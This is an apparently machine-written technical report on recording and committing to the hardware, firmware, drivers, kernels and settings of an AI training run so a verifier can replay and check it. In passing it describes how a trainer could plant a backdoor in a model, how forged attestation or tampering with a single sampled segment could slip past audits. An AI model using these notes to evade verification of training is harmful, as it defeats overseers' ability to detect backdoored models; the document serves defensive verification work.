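# Binding an AI Training Run to Its Hardware and Software Toolchain

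## What it means to tie a training run to its hardware and software

Binding a training run to its hardware and software toolchain means recording which accelerators, firmware, drivers, compilers and libraries were used to train an AI model, and linking that record to the run so that nobody can later change the record unnoticed. The toolchain is all the software between the training code and the chip. The trainer runs the training and makes claims about it, and the verifier, which some papers call an auditor, checks those claims. A verifier might be a company that paid a cloud service to train a model and wants to know whether the service added its own data, planted a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that certain inputs trigger) or stopped early to save money. It might also be a government agency checking that a large run followed agreed rules.

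Suppose a trainer publishes a model's weights along with the training code and data. A verifier reruns the code on a different type of GPU and computes a digest of the resulting weights, which is the short, fixed-length output of a cryptographic hash function. If this digest differs from the trainer's, the trainer may have used undisclosed data, or the two GPUs may have rounded a few sums differently and the differences grew over thousands of steps. The verifier can't tell which from the digests, because changing the last bit of one weight alters a digest as thoroughly as substituting a completely different model.

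In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) fixed the software version and random seed, switched on the library flags for deterministic algorithms, and trained on three types of NVIDIA GPU. The runs still diverged. Models that diverge like this can reach similar overall accuracy but give very different predictions on individual inputs. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) argue that a rerun is therefore unlikely to expose an attacker who takes over a training cluster and produces a backdoored model. A mismatch "proves nothing", because a rerun would not have matched an untampered model either.

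### Steps, kernels and hash trees

In each training step, the program computes the model's error on a batch of data, works out the gradient (how the error changes with each weight) and updates the weights. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights at some step, usually with the internal state of the optimizer, the rule that makes the updates. The accelerator is the chip that does the arithmetic. It runs kernels, which are single programs, such as one matrix multiplication, that each run across thousands of parallel threads. A compiler translates kernels from source code into the chip's instructions, and system software called a driver sends them to the chip.

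Digital signatures and Merkle trees are two more tools from cryptography. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can compute for a given message, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. A Merkle tree is a tree of hashes whose leaves are digests of the items to protect, such as all the checkpoints of a run. Each node above the leaves is a digest of the nodes directly below it, up to a single root. Whoever publishes the root has committed to every item. To show later that one checkpoint out of 1,024 belongs to the tree, the trainer gives the verifier that checkpoint and ten neighbouring digests, and the verifier uses them to recompute the root.

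The tree also makes disputes easy to narrow down. In the scheme that Srivastava and colleagues adapt, the verifier repeats the training, builds a second tree and compares the roots. If the roots differ, the two parties descend the trees until they find two consecutive checkpoints, the earlier one identical in both runs and the later one different. A judge then has to examine only the training between them. The method requires honest reruns to give identical bits, because otherwise the search ends at the first harmless rounding difference.

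### Why two correct runs can differ

Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating point, a format with a limited number of digits, and round after each operation. The order of a sum therefore matters. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in FP16, a 16-bit format whose largest value is 65504. Take the three numbers 65504, −65504 and 1:

- (65504 + (−65504)) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1
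- 65504 + (−65504 + 1) = 65504 + (−65504) = 0

In the second line, the sum in brackets should be −65503. FP16 numbers of that size are 32 apart, so the chip rounds it back to −65504 and the 1 is lost. Both answers follow FP16's rules.

A GPU adds thousands of numbers at once, in an order that depends on its design and on the kernel the software library picks. Badash and colleagues report that a product of two four-number vectors, whose true value is 0.002, comes out as 0.0020 on an NVIDIA A100 and as 0 on an L40S. This is hard to reconcile with their later remark that the L40S's generation follows the same structure as the A100's. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) provide firmer evidence in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*. They ran seven matrix multiplications with identical inputs on an A100, an L40S and an H100. With NVIDIA's own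 library, none of the seven gave the same bits on all three chips. Whenever the results from two chips differed, 88 to 99% of the output numbers were different, by at most about five millionths of the output's scale. When the team switched to kernels that fix the order of every addition based only on the shape of the problem, all seven multiplications gave identical results across the chips. These tests covered inference, which means running a finished model, but training relies on the same kind of multiplication.

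Determinism means that a computation gives the same bits every time it runs on the same machine and software. Cross-hardware reproducibility means that it gives the same bits on different kinds of hardware. PyTorch, a widely used training framework, has a setting that substitutes deterministic algorithms where they exist and raises an error for operations known to have none. PyTorch's documentation, *Reproducibility* (2026), does not guarantee complete reproducibility across releases, individual code changes or platforms. The setting therefore helps a verifier who has the trainer's exact machine and software, but does little for one who has a different GPU.

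In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a language model whose individual training steps can be repeated bit for bit on other hardware. Cesarano and Monperrus's claim that training is inherently non-reproducible, even on the same infrastructure, is therefore too strong. It does describe ordinary training, where nobody has done the work needed to make the steps repeatable.

### Declared, attested or confirmed by replay

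A claim about a run's environment can rest on the trainer's word, on a device's signature or on a recomputation.

A declared environment is one that the trainer simply states, ideally in an environment manifest, which is a machine-readable list of the hardware and toolchain used in the run. Signing the manifest shows who made the statement and exposes later edits, but it does not make the statement true. *AIBoMGen* (2026) improves on a list that the trainer writes alone. It describes a system in which an engineer submits a job to a training platform, which records hashes during training and issues a signed bill of materials. A verifier can then check that a dataset or model file is the one in the record. The prototype handles classification and regression, and supports only TensorFlow. The record is good evidence for a verifier who trusts the platform's operator. Otherwise, it is still a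 declaration, made by the platform instead of the trainer.

An attested environment comes with a signed statement from a device or program about what hardware or software is running. This prevents the trainer from simply claiming a convenient driver version, but the verifier now has to trust whoever controls the signing key. Cesarano and Monperrus make this objection to SLSA and in-toto, two frameworks for signed records of how software was made. An adversary who compromises the attesting machinery can produce validly signed records for a poisoned run. Srivastava and colleagues raise a similar worry about hardware, where an attacker who extracts the attestation key from a single GPU can void the client's guarantees. Such a statement also doesn't show that the run used the right data, since a machine with the approved firmware and driver can still train on the wrong data.

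Replay means recomputing part of the run and comparing the result with what the trainer recorded. The trainer must keep the materials this requires, such as the training transcript proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which consists of code, data order and weight snapshots. Replay tests the computation itself, which the other kinds of evidence do not. How much it reveals about the environment depends on whether the arithmetic gives the same bits on every chip. If chips round differently, an exact match obtained with A100 arithmetic is some evidence that an A100, or something that computes like one, did the work. But the verifier needs the trainer's declaration first to know which arithmetic to use. For example, the method of Badash and colleagues, which imitates GPU multiplication on an ordinary processor, requires knowing which GPU the trainer used. If the arithmetic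 gives the same bits everywhere, the replay will match no matter which chip the trainer used, so it does not test the hardware entry in the manifest. This matters only to a verifier who needs to know which chips ran, for example to count the computing power in use, and who therefore still needs attestation or some other evidence.

### From reproducible builds to Hatta's requirements

Software distributors faced a version of this problem earlier. Users of open-source programs can read the source code, but most install a compiled binary, and a compromised build server could insert code that isn't in the source. The remedy is a reproducible build, which Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* describes as one where any party with the same source, build environment and instructions can recreate the specified outputs bit for bit. The outputs are usually compared by hash.

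Reproducible Builds' *History* traces the practice to work on GNU tools in the early 1990s, which later developers had largely forgotten. Bitcoin developers revived it in 2011 with a build tool called Gitian, because users needed assurance that their downloads were not corrupted. The Tor Browser and the Linux distribution Debian took it up in 2013. Debian's first large rebuild, in September 2013, reproduced 24% of 5,240 source packages. By May 2026 the figure was above 98% on every processor architecture, according to Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing*. That month, Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian's software now stops new packages from moving towards release if others cannot reproduce them, and also stops existing packages that are no longer reproducible. Gevers said in a follow-up message that there would be exceptions.

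Much of that progress came from deciding what to do about the build environment. Reproducible Builds' *Recording the build environment* says that developers can either make an aspect of the environment irrelevant to the output or record it so that others can recreate it. Debian records the environment in a .buildinfo file, the nearest forerunner of an environment manifest, which lists the processor architecture and the name and version of every package in the build environment. According to the Debian wiki, someone who signs this file claims to have carried out the build as recorded, but claims nothing about the quality or safety of the result. A package's name and version don't fix its exact bits, and the same page leaves digests of the installed packages to a possible future extension.

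In June 2026 the researcher Masayuki Hatta carried the idea over to AI. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, starts from copyleft, the licensing technique that obliges distributors of a program to pass on its source code. Copyleft assumes that the source really does yield the program. For a trained model that assumption fails, Hatta argues, because code, data, random numbers, toolchain and hardware jointly determine the weights, and publishing some of them does not let anyone check the rest. The paper sets out seven requirements, of which the first three bear directly on binding:

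- **R1, complete input enumeration.** The trainer specifies in machine-readable form everything that determines the model: the exact training data, the preprocessing code with pinned versions, the settings, the initial weights or seed, the optimizer's state whenever a checkpoint is saved, and a "hash-verifiable description" of the hardware and toolchain.
- **R2, a deterministic pipeline.** The declared inputs must reproduce the declared outputs bit for bit, directly or after a known-equivalent transformation. Where scale makes that infeasible, the trainer states a "reproducibility budget", meaning how much numerical difference is admissible and which statistical test certifies it.
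- **R3, toolchain and hardware binding.** The trainer either binds the run to specific hardware and discloses it, or ships software that removes the hardware differences.

The options in R3 are the same two that the reproducible-builds project faced, and each has a drawback. Binding the run to disclosed hardware lets the trainer keep its kernels unchanged, but a verifier then needs the same chips, or an exact simulation of them, for as long as anyone may want to check the run. Shipping software that removes the differences between machines lets people with other hardware check the run, but it slows training. Hatta describes that software as patched libraries that replace non-deterministic primitives, but this is not enough. In the tests by Cooper and colleagues, results differed because different chips used different kernels, and a kernel can give the same result every time on each of two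 GPUs while the results differ between them. The replacement therefore has to fix the order and rounding of the arithmetic on every supported chip.

Hatta's paper states requirements but does not implement them. It gives no format for the hash-verifiable description, no list of fields, and no procedure for checking a description against a real machine.

### How many checks are enough

Replaying an entire large run would cost about as much as the run, so verifiers sample. An early scheme, *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020), already had the trainer put the details of training into a hash tree and sign the root, with an option for the verifier to check only part of it. The arithmetic behind sampling is short. If a fraction *p* of the segments of a run is faulty, one random check misses the faults with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* independent checks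 all miss with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of finding at least one fault is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if a tenth of a training run is faulty, 29 checks give a 95% chance of detection. Reaching the same chance takes 299 checks if 1% of the run is faulty, and nearly 3,000 if 0.1% is. These numbers don't depend on the length of the run. Sampling without repeats makes detection slightly more likely. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) gives an example with a smaller sample: if an adversary tampers with 100 of 1,000 blocks and the client checks 10, the client has about a 65% chance of catching the tampering.

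The formula assumes that the trainer cannot predict the draws. Nguyen and colleagues have the trainer commit to each epoch (one pass through the data) with a Merkle root before the verifier picks segments from it. They point out a weakness in their own design. If the verifier draws a fixed total of *k* segments and reveals them epoch by epoch, a trainer who has seen all *k* knows that the rest of the run will go unchecked. They suggest deciding independently whether to check each segment, so that past draws reveal nothing about later ones.

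The formula also assumes that a check detects any fault it lands on. In their experiments, on small networks of at most 500,000 parameters, one fabricated run passed even though the verifier had selected a partly fabricated segment for checking. The segment's error was 0.58 on a scale where complete fabrication scores 1, below the tolerance of 0.65 that the verifier had set to allow for rounding on the GPU. If a check detects a fault only with probability *d*, *p* in the formula becomes *pd*. At *d* = one half, the number of checks needed rises from 29 to 59. Exact reproducibility removes the need for such a tolerance.

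Sampling is weakest against a trainer who needs to change very little. Tampering with a single segment may be enough to plant a backdoor, and Nguyen and colleagues put the chance of catching it at between 1.5 and 12% in their runs with ten checks.

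## Which parts of the hardware and software change the result

For an exact match, a replay has to perform the same operations in the same order as the original run, so the manifest has to record whatever determines that order. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that a GPU nearly always adds numbers in a fixed order, which depends on the chip, the software and the sizes of the matrices, so a verifier who knows all three can repeat it. The exception is atomic addition, in which many threads add to the same memory location in whatever order they finish. That order depends on things like cache contents and clock speed, so it can change between two runs on the same machine. Since no manifest entry can make it repeatable, the trainer has to use a kernel that avoids atomic addition.

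For inference that runs on NVIDIA chips and uses no atomic additions, Cankaya concludes that a verifier needs five items: the chip model, the exact weights, the way the model is split among GPUs, the software versions (including any custom kernels) and the batch size at each step. For training, the list must also cover the backward pass, which computes the gradients, and the collective operations that combine results from many accelerators. Atomic additions are also more common in training. They appear in some versions of the backward pass in FlashAttention-3, a kernel for the attention layers of language models.

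### The chip

Accelerators do most of their arithmetic in matrix units, which NVIDIA calls tensor cores. These multiply small blocks of numbers and add up the products. The circuit fixes the order and precision of these innermost sums, and both vary between chip generations. Software can combine the blocks in different ways but can't change the arithmetic within a block. GPUs also have special function units, which use lookup tables to approximate exponentials, reciprocals and square roots. Cankaya found that these units always give the same result for the same input, but that the result can differ from the correctly rounded value by two units in the last place, and that the tables differ between architectures. Cooper and colleagues note that the GPU's ordinary scalar cores follow the IEEE 754 standard for floating-point arithmetic, so a multiply-add on given numbers has the same result on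 every architecture.

Two chips of the same model seem to produce the same results. Cankaya got identical outputs from A100s at two cloud providers, even though one was a plug-in card (PCIe) and the other a module in NVIDIA's SXM format. A replay therefore needs the same model of chip, but not the original one.

The marketing name can be too coarse, however. In its manual for the *cuBLAS* matrix library (2026), NVIDIA guarantees bit-identical results only between GPUs with the same architecture and the same number of streaming multiprocessors, the blocks of computing units that make up a GPU. The name "H100" covers variants with different numbers of multiprocessors. Results can differ between chips that differ in this way. For example, the A30 and A100 share an architecture, but the A30 has about half as many multiprocessors. *Brain-Aligned Latent Actions* (2026), a robotics paper, reports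 that a trained model that sorts robot video frames into discrete codes gave different codes on the two chips in 2.5 to 8% of 10,240 cases.

### Firmware, and items that matter only for security

Firmware is the software, stored on a device, that starts and manages it. Cankaya found that minor firmware differences left outputs unchanged, which is unsurprising because firmware doesn't normally choose the kernels. But firmware controls clock speeds and power limits, which affect thread timing, so it could still change the result of a kernel that uses atomic additions.

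Much of the firmware in a manifest is listed only for security. The boot loader, the firmware of storage devices and the baseboard management controller (a small computer that lets administrators control a server remotely) do no training arithmetic. But an attacker who controls one of them may be able to replace the driver, alter weights in memory or make the machine report a false configuration. A verifier should therefore treat an unexpected version of the management firmware as a reason to distrust what the machine attested. It almost certainly doesn't explain why a replay failed, though an unexpected library version may.

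The operating system belongs in both groups. Its security matters for the same reasons, and it also supplies a math library to programs running on the CPU. Many language models encode each word's position with sines and cosines, and Cankaya notes that their computed values depend on the library. Different versions of the same library can also give different results for a fraction of inputs.

### Drivers and compilers

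When a program ships finished machine code, the driver can do little to change the arithmetic. But a program can instead ship its kernels in PTX, NVIDIA's intermediate assembly language, which the driver translates when the program loads. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, point out that a driver update can then change the bits of the result even though the program is the same. NVIDIA uses this mechanism to let cuBLAS run on GPUs newer than the library. The manifest should state the driver version and whether each kernel shipped as machine code or as PTX.

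Compilers change results mainly by merging operations. A fused multiply-add computes *a* × *b* + *c* and rounds once, while separate multiply and add instructions round twice. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and computes 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. The exact product is 5.6088, so the fused operation returns 0.0088. Separate instructions round the product to 5.61 before subtracting and return 0.01.

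- Separate instructions round the product to 5.61, and the answer is 0.01.
- A fused instruction keeps the exact product until the end, and the answer is 0.0088.

The source code may not show which of these will happen. Cankaya found that NVIDIA's compiler fused a multiplication and an addition that the programmer had placed in different functions, and turned a division into multiplication by a reciprocal. Compilers also offer "fast-math" options, which allow faster approximations. Yang and colleagues report that the vendor's assembler, which runs after the compiler, may also reorder a sum if it determines that this is safe. A digest of the compiled kernel captures all these changes, whereas a record of the source code and compiler version does so only if the build is reproducible.

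Some choices affect only speed. Yang and colleagues show that the number of threads, and the number of values each thread holds, can change the order of addition, but the number of memory loads a kernel keeps in flight does not. They wrote a descriptor for matrix multiplications that records only the parameters that determine the arithmetic, and used it to rebuild cuBLAS multiplications in Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels. Their versions matched NVIDIA's bit for bit in every test on three recent NVIDIA GPUs, apart from cases affected by a bug they had found in cuBLAS. So for matrix multiplication, at least, a short description can be enough to reproduce the result exactly.

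### Library kernels and automatic tuning

A library such as cuBLAS contains many kernels for the same matrix multiplication. Some use a technique called split-K, which divides each long sum into sections that different parts of the chip add at the same time. This helps when the matrices are too small to occupy the whole chip. The library picks a kernel according to the shape of the matrices, the number format, the chip and the library version. Cankaya found no obvious pattern in the choices and had to build a catalogue by querying the library for the kernel it would use for each shape.

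Batch size affects an input's result because the number of inputs the GPU processes together changes the shape of the matrices. In Cankaya's tests, the content of the other inputs in the batch never changed the result. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) reports that when the experimenters held the matrix shapes fixed, repeated runs were bitwise identical under all 448 conditions they tried.

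A new library version can bring new kernels or new rules for choosing among them. Cankaya ran a 7-billion-parameter language model on A100s with different versions of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform. The model's intermediate values differed by 1 to 5% between versions 11.8 and 12.1, but were identical in all 29 sampled layers between 12.8 and 12.9. Cankaya attributes both results to cuBLAS, whose release notes list relevant changes between the first two versions and none for the A100 between the second two. A verifier who sees a new version number therefore knows only that something may have changed, and needs a test or a list of the kernels to find out whether it did.

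Automatic tuning makes the choice of kernel even less predictable. A tuner times several versions of a kernel on the machine and keeps the fastest. Cooper and colleagues ran the same search on an A100, an L40S and an H100, and it selected the same configuration for only three of nine matrix shapes. When they repeated the search on one device, the winner changed for one of the nine shapes because timing noise changed the order of nearly equal candidates. According to PyTorch, the optional benchmarking in cuDNN, NVIDIA's library for neural networks, can also select different convolution algorithms on the same machine. Recording only that tuning was on is therefore not enough, and the trainer has to save the winning configurations or switch tuning off.

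### When FP32 isn't FP32

The number format can also change with no sign of it in the training code. FP32, the 32-bit format, stores 23 bits of each number's mantissa, the part that holds its digits. On NVIDIA GPUs from the A100's generation onward, tensor cores can process FP32 inputs faster in a mode called TF32, which uses only the first ten of those bits. The next number after 1 that TF32 can represent is about 1.00098, so multiplying by the identity matrix, which should change nothing, can turn 1.0004 into 1. The inputs and outputs still have the FP32 type, so checking the types won't detect the change.

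PyTorch 1.7 introduced TF32 and turned it on by default for matrix multiplications and convolutions, according to *PyTorch and TensorFloat32*, a post on the project's developer forum. *Precision and Accelerating*, a guide for users of the medical imaging framework MONAI, shows that TF32 has been off by default for matrix multiplications since PyTorch 1.12. It is still on by default for convolutions. Upgrading PyTorch could therefore change the arithmetic that the same script uses on the same GPU.

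A log of the settings may not show whether a run used FP32 or TF32. In *Influence of `torch.backends.cudnn.fp32_precision`*, a user notes that this setting prints "none" by default, which identifies neither format. Cooper and colleagues found that PyTorch's TF32 switch has no effect on kernels written in Triton, which use TF32 for FP32 inputs unless the programmer specifies another format for each operation. A trainer can find out which format ran by recording the kernels that the GPU executed.

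Environment variables, which the operating system passes to a program when it starts, can also change the result. Users can set one that makes NVIDIA's cuBLAS library emulate FP32 multiplication on some recent chips. The library splits each number into three 16-bit pieces, multiplies the pieces and adds up nine partial products. NVIDIA says the accuracy is the same or better, but the results don't follow the IEEE standard, and their bits can differ from those of ordinary FP32 multiplication. Setting the variable doesn't change the code, the framework or the driver, so the manifest needs to record environment variables too.

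### Random numbers and hidden inputs

Random number generators don't affect rounding, but they determine the initial weights, the order of the data, and which values are zeroed in dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of the network. Seeding one generator is often not enough. According to PyTorch's documentation, users should separately seed the generators in PyTorch, Python and NumPy, any generator objects that a library creates, and the worker processes that load data. The documentation also cautions that identical seeds may not give the same results on a CPU and a GPU. To replay from a checkpoint partway through a run, a verifier needs the state of every generator at that point, since the seeds give only the starting state.

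The environment can also add inputs unnoticed. Cooper and colleagues traced one apparent hardware difference to a Llama model's template, which put the current date into every prompt. Tests that ran past midnight therefore compared different inputs. The researchers saw up to 37.6% of prompts diverge between GPUs for this reason alone.

### Several devices and the order of their sums

When training runs on many GPUs, each GPU usually computes gradients for its share of the batch, and a collective operation called all-reduce adds them up and gives every GPU the total. Suppose four GPUs hold *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. Passing the gradients around a ring might give the sum ((*a* + *b*) + *c*) + *d*, while combining them in a tree gives (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*), which can round differently.

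NCCL, NVIDIA's library for collective operations, chooses its own algorithm and protocol. According to an answer on NVIDIA's forum, *NCCL allreduce in a high performance DGX A100 cluster*, it examines how the machines are connected, estimates how long each of up to nine combinations would take for a message of the given size, and uses the fastest. Small changes in the network or in the arrangement of the ring can alter results from one run to the next, according to an answer in an older PyTorch forum thread, *Why changing the backends of ddp from NCCL to GLOO*.

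NVIDIA provides settings that let a trainer control much of this. `NCCL_ALGO` and `NCCL_PROTO` restrict the algorithm and protocol, `NCCL_TOPO_FILE` supplies a description of the machine's connections, and `NCCL_TUNER_PLUGIN` loads outside code that can influence the choice. `NCCL_NVLS_ENABLE` controls whether network switches may do some of the adding. If they do, the switches can also change the bits of the result. The manifest also needs to record how the devices are numbered. AMD's *Collective Operations* notes that in a reduce-scatter, where each device receives one block of the total, the numbering determines which device gets which block.

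The number of devices affects the result only where it changes how a sum is computed or the shape of a matrix. Cankaya spread the layers of a model over one, two and four A100s and got the same bits each time, because the GPUs only passed finished results from one to the next. Spreading a single layer over several GPUs can change the bits if it divides a sum between them. Dividing a fixed batch among more GPUs adds terms to the all-reduce and gives each GPU smaller matrices, for which the library may choose other kernels.

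### What deterministic mode promises

PyTorch's *torch.use_deterministic_algorithms* setting is meant to make operations give the same output for the same input "when run on the same software and hardware". Some operations still raise an error when it is on, including running totals of floating-point numbers on a GPU. The setting also stops PyTorch's compiler from running timing tests that could affect the numerical results.

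A run can easily remain non-deterministic even with the switch on. The switch has an option that replaces errors with warnings, so that one operation doesn't block a large run. But with that option on, according to PyTorch, the fast attention kernels keep their default backward pass, which is non-deterministic. The manifest must therefore record the option as well as the switch. PyTorch also doesn't detect certain operations that write several values to the same place in memory, and it can't guarantee that custom kernels are deterministic.

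The switch covers different operations in different versions of PyTorch. An older edition of *torch.use_deterministic_algorithms* lists the gradient of three-dimensional max pooling among the operations that raise an error, while the current edition lists it as deterministic. With the switch off, PyTorch does not guarantee repeatable results. In *Embedding became non-deterministic in PyTorch 2.11*, a user who upgraded from version 2.8 to 2.12 found that some models stopped giving repeatable results, and traced this to a new kernel for the gradients of embedding layers, which turn words into vectors. A PyTorch developer replied that only the switch guarantees determinism, and agreed that the documentation should have listed the operation.

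The libraries underneath have conditions of their own. NVIDIA guarantees that cuBLAS repeats its results within one toolkit version, but the guarantee lapses in two cases:

- **Several streams.** A program can send work to the GPU through several queues at once, called streams. cuBLAS may then choose different kernels depending on the working memory available. The trainer can prevent this by giving each stream its own working memory, or by setting the variable `CUBLAS_WORKSPACE_CONFIG`.
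- **Emulated 64-bit arithmetic.** If cuBLAS runs out of working memory, it may go back to the chip's native arithmetic for that call. Reserving enough memory in advance prevents this.

Older versions of PyTorch raised an error if `CUBLAS_WORKSPACE_CONFIG` was missing. The documentation page for the switch no longer mentions the variable, so a trainer shouldn't rely on PyTorch to check that it is set.

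None of these promises extends to a different type of GPU. NVIDIA's CUB library does have a setting for identical results on different GPUs, which works by sorting numbers into a fixed set of bins by size before adding them. But the setting applies only to CUB's own sums, not to the matrix multiplications that dominate training.

### Deterministic kernels at a large developer

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, is the best evidence against deterministic training's reputation for being slow, which a trainer might give as a reason to refuse it. The report describes kernels for both training and inference that are deterministic and batch-invariant, meaning that a token's result is the same wherever it sits in a batch. DeepSeek built them for its own purposes, including tracing sudden jumps in the training error and keeping training and inference consistent.

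DeepSeek's changes match the causes above. It replaced cuBLAS with its own matrix library and gave up split-K in most cases. Its earlier kernels for the backward pass of attention used atomic additions. Now each multiprocessor adds into its own buffer, and a later step sums the buffers in a fixed order. The model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. GPUs returning gradients used to compete for places in a shared buffer, but DeepSeek now works out the order of tokens beforehand and gives each sending GPU a separate area. Its kernel compiler turns fast-math off by default.

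*DeepSeek-V4* reports "minimal performance overhead" and says that its matrix multiplications match or beat ordinary split-K in most major cases. It gives no figure for the slowdown of a whole training run. Yang and colleagues cite performance losses of about 20% in matrix multiplication for an earlier set of batch-invariant kernels, so keeping the slowdown small seems to take considerable engineering. DeepSeek is also only one company, and it describes repeatability on its own systems, not agreement between different kinds of chip. Still, at least one leading developer already wanted the deterministic kernels that a verifier would ask for.

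### How large the differences are

Most measurements concern inference. Yuan and colleagues (2025), whose results Cooper and colleagues summarise, ran language models under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, with the models always choosing the most likely next token. Accuracy on a 30-problem mathematics competition varied by up to 9%, or about three answers, and answers differed in length by up to 9,000 tokens. Reasoning models wrote different text on essentially every problem, usually diverging within the first hundred tokens.

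Average scores often hide differences in output caused by hardware or software. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) ran a 1.7-billion-parameter model on two GPUs of the same architecture, with identical software and batch-invariant kernels. The output tokens differed in about 58% of calls, yet accuracy never differed by more than 0.01. Matching benchmark scores from a trainer are therefore very weak evidence that the environments match.

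Batch size alone can affect many answers or none, depending on how the model generates them. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* tested a small model on 96 addition problems, first one at a time and then each alongside three others. Batching the problems changed 56% of the answers when the method fed blends of possible words back into the model, but none with ordinary generation. In Cankaya's rough ranking for inference, number format matters most, followed by the choice of attention kernel, the chip model, and then batch size and how the work is divided among GPUs.

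There is less evidence about training. Srivastava and colleagues showed that runs on three GPU types diverge, as described earlier. In *Brain-Aligned Latent Actions*, one run moved from an A100 to an A10 and back, and neither move was bit-exact. Other interrupted runs in the project resumed with identical bits. *CertiSum* (2026) shows that differences between chips can be avoided. It trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on NVIDIA and AMD GPUs, using arithmetic designed to match on both, and the final weights and optimizer state were identical, with one GPU or four.

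The table lists what a manifest should record for each layer.

| Layer | Effect on bits | What identifies it | How often it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix and special function units | Set the rounding and the order of the innermost sums | Exact chip model, architecture, number of multiprocessors | Only when the chip does |
| Accelerator firmware | None seen from minor differences; timing could reorder atomic additions | Version and digest | With vendor updates |
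| Boot and management firmware | None expected; matters for security | Version and digest of each component | With vendor updates |
| Driver | Possible if it translates kernels at load time | Version; whether kernels ship as machine code or PTX | With system updates |
| Compiler | Fuses, approximates or reorders operations | Version, options, digest of each compiled kernel | At each build, or during the run if it compiles on demand |
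| Library kernels | Set the order of longer sums | Library version, kernel used for each shape, memory and emulation settings | With each release; the kernel can change with every new shape |
| Automatic tuning | Selects kernels that add in different orders | Saved winning configurations | Potentially at every launch |
| Framework and flags | Switch kernels and number formats | Exact build, all flags and environment variables | With each release; flags can change during a run |
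| Random number generators | Change the weights, data order and dropout | Seeds, library versions, state at each checkpoint | State changes with every draw |
| Number and layout of devices | Changes matrix shapes and where sums divide | Division of the model and batch, numbering of devices | When machines join, fail or leave |
| Collective operations | Set the order in which gradients add up | Library version, algorithm, protocol, network layout | At launch, with message size, or when the network changes |

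## Writing the description and committing to it with a hash

Once a trainer knows which parts of the environment affect the result, turning them into a binding takes six steps:

1. Collect the fields on each machine with a script that reads them from the system.
2. Next to each version name, add a digest of the actual file wherever the trainer can read it.
3. Write the manifest in a canonical form, so that the same facts always give the same bytes.
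4. Hash each field together with its own salt, a random value that prevents guessing, and combine the digests in a Merkle tree.
5. Sign the root and have an outside party timestamp it before training starts.
6. Include the root in the record of every checkpoint.

The canonical form matters because a hash depends on a record's exact bytes, not its meaning. Most of the formats below use JSON, a text format in which the same record can be written in many ways. For example, `{"count":8,"model":"H100"}` and `{"model": "H100", "count": 8}` state the same facts but have unrelated digests. A canonical form fixes the order of the keys, the spacing, and the way to write numbers and special characters. The internet specification RFC 8785 gives such rules for JSON. A trainer who only wants to sign a file can skip this and keep the exact bytes. But if a verifier inspects a machine, writes a fresh manifest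 and compares digests, both sides need to follow the same rules. Serial numbers and collection times belong in a separate field, because otherwise two identically configured machines would never match.

### Version names and file digests

Whoever builds a piece of software chooses its version name, so a trainer can edit one line of a library, rebuild it and keep the same version number. Even without deceit, two distributors may compile the same release with different options, which can change the rounding. A hash of the installed file reveals both kinds of difference. General guidance on software inventories has also moved towards hashes. In July 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and 17 partner organisations published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*. According to TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components*, the guidance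 raises the number of basic fields from seven to 17 and adds component hashes and digital signatures. The guidance covers AI systems but creates no legal duty.

The name should stay in the manifest, because someone who has neither the file nor a published list of digests can't tell what a digest refers to. A digest changes if any byte of the file changes, even if that byte can't affect training, as with a build date stored inside a library. A mismatch therefore shows only that two files differ, and the verifier has to replay training or compare the code to learn whether the difference matters.

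Trainers often package the framework and its libraries in a container image, and one digest of the image covers thousands of files. The image normally leaves out the GPU's kernel driver, which belongs to the host machine, so the trainer has to hash the driver separately. Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules* notes that an image saved to a local file loses the digest that the online registry gave it but keeps an image ID, which is a different hash. The manifest should state which of the two it contains.

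Some files are out of the trainer's reach. A GPU may report its firmware version without letting anyone read the firmware, and on rented machines the cloud provider controls the management controller and the hypervisor, the software that divides a server into virtual machines. The trainer can then do one of three things:

- **Ask the supplier for a signed digest.** SLSA's *Build Environment track*, a working draft on securing the machines that build software, has a rule of this type. Producers who can't publish a system image, for example to protect intellectual property, must distribute a signed statement of its expected hash.
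- **Use the device's own signed measurement**, if the hardware can produce one.
- **Record the version that the device reports**, and label it as reported.

If none of these works, the field should read "unknown", because a blank could also mean that the trainer forgot the field or that it doesn't apply.

### A manifest for one machine with eight GPUs

The manifest below describes a single machine. The values are invented and the digests are shortened. The canonical form has no line breaks, but they are included here for readability.

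```
{"accelerators":{"count":8,"model":"H100 SXM 80GB","multiprocessors":132},
"container":{"name":"train-image","sha256":"7be1..."},
"driver":{"sha256":"91c4...","version":"580.10"},
"firmware":{"gpu":"96.00","sha256":"unknown","source":"reported"},
"layout":{"batch_per_gpu":4,"data_parallel":8,"ranks":[0,1,2,3,4,5,6,7]},
"run":{"code":"c02d...","id":"run-0417"},
"settings":{"sha256":"e83a..."},
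"tuning":{"sha256":"5f09..."}}
```

The settings file lists every framework flag and environment variable. The tuning file holds the saved kernel configurations and the choices made for collective operations.

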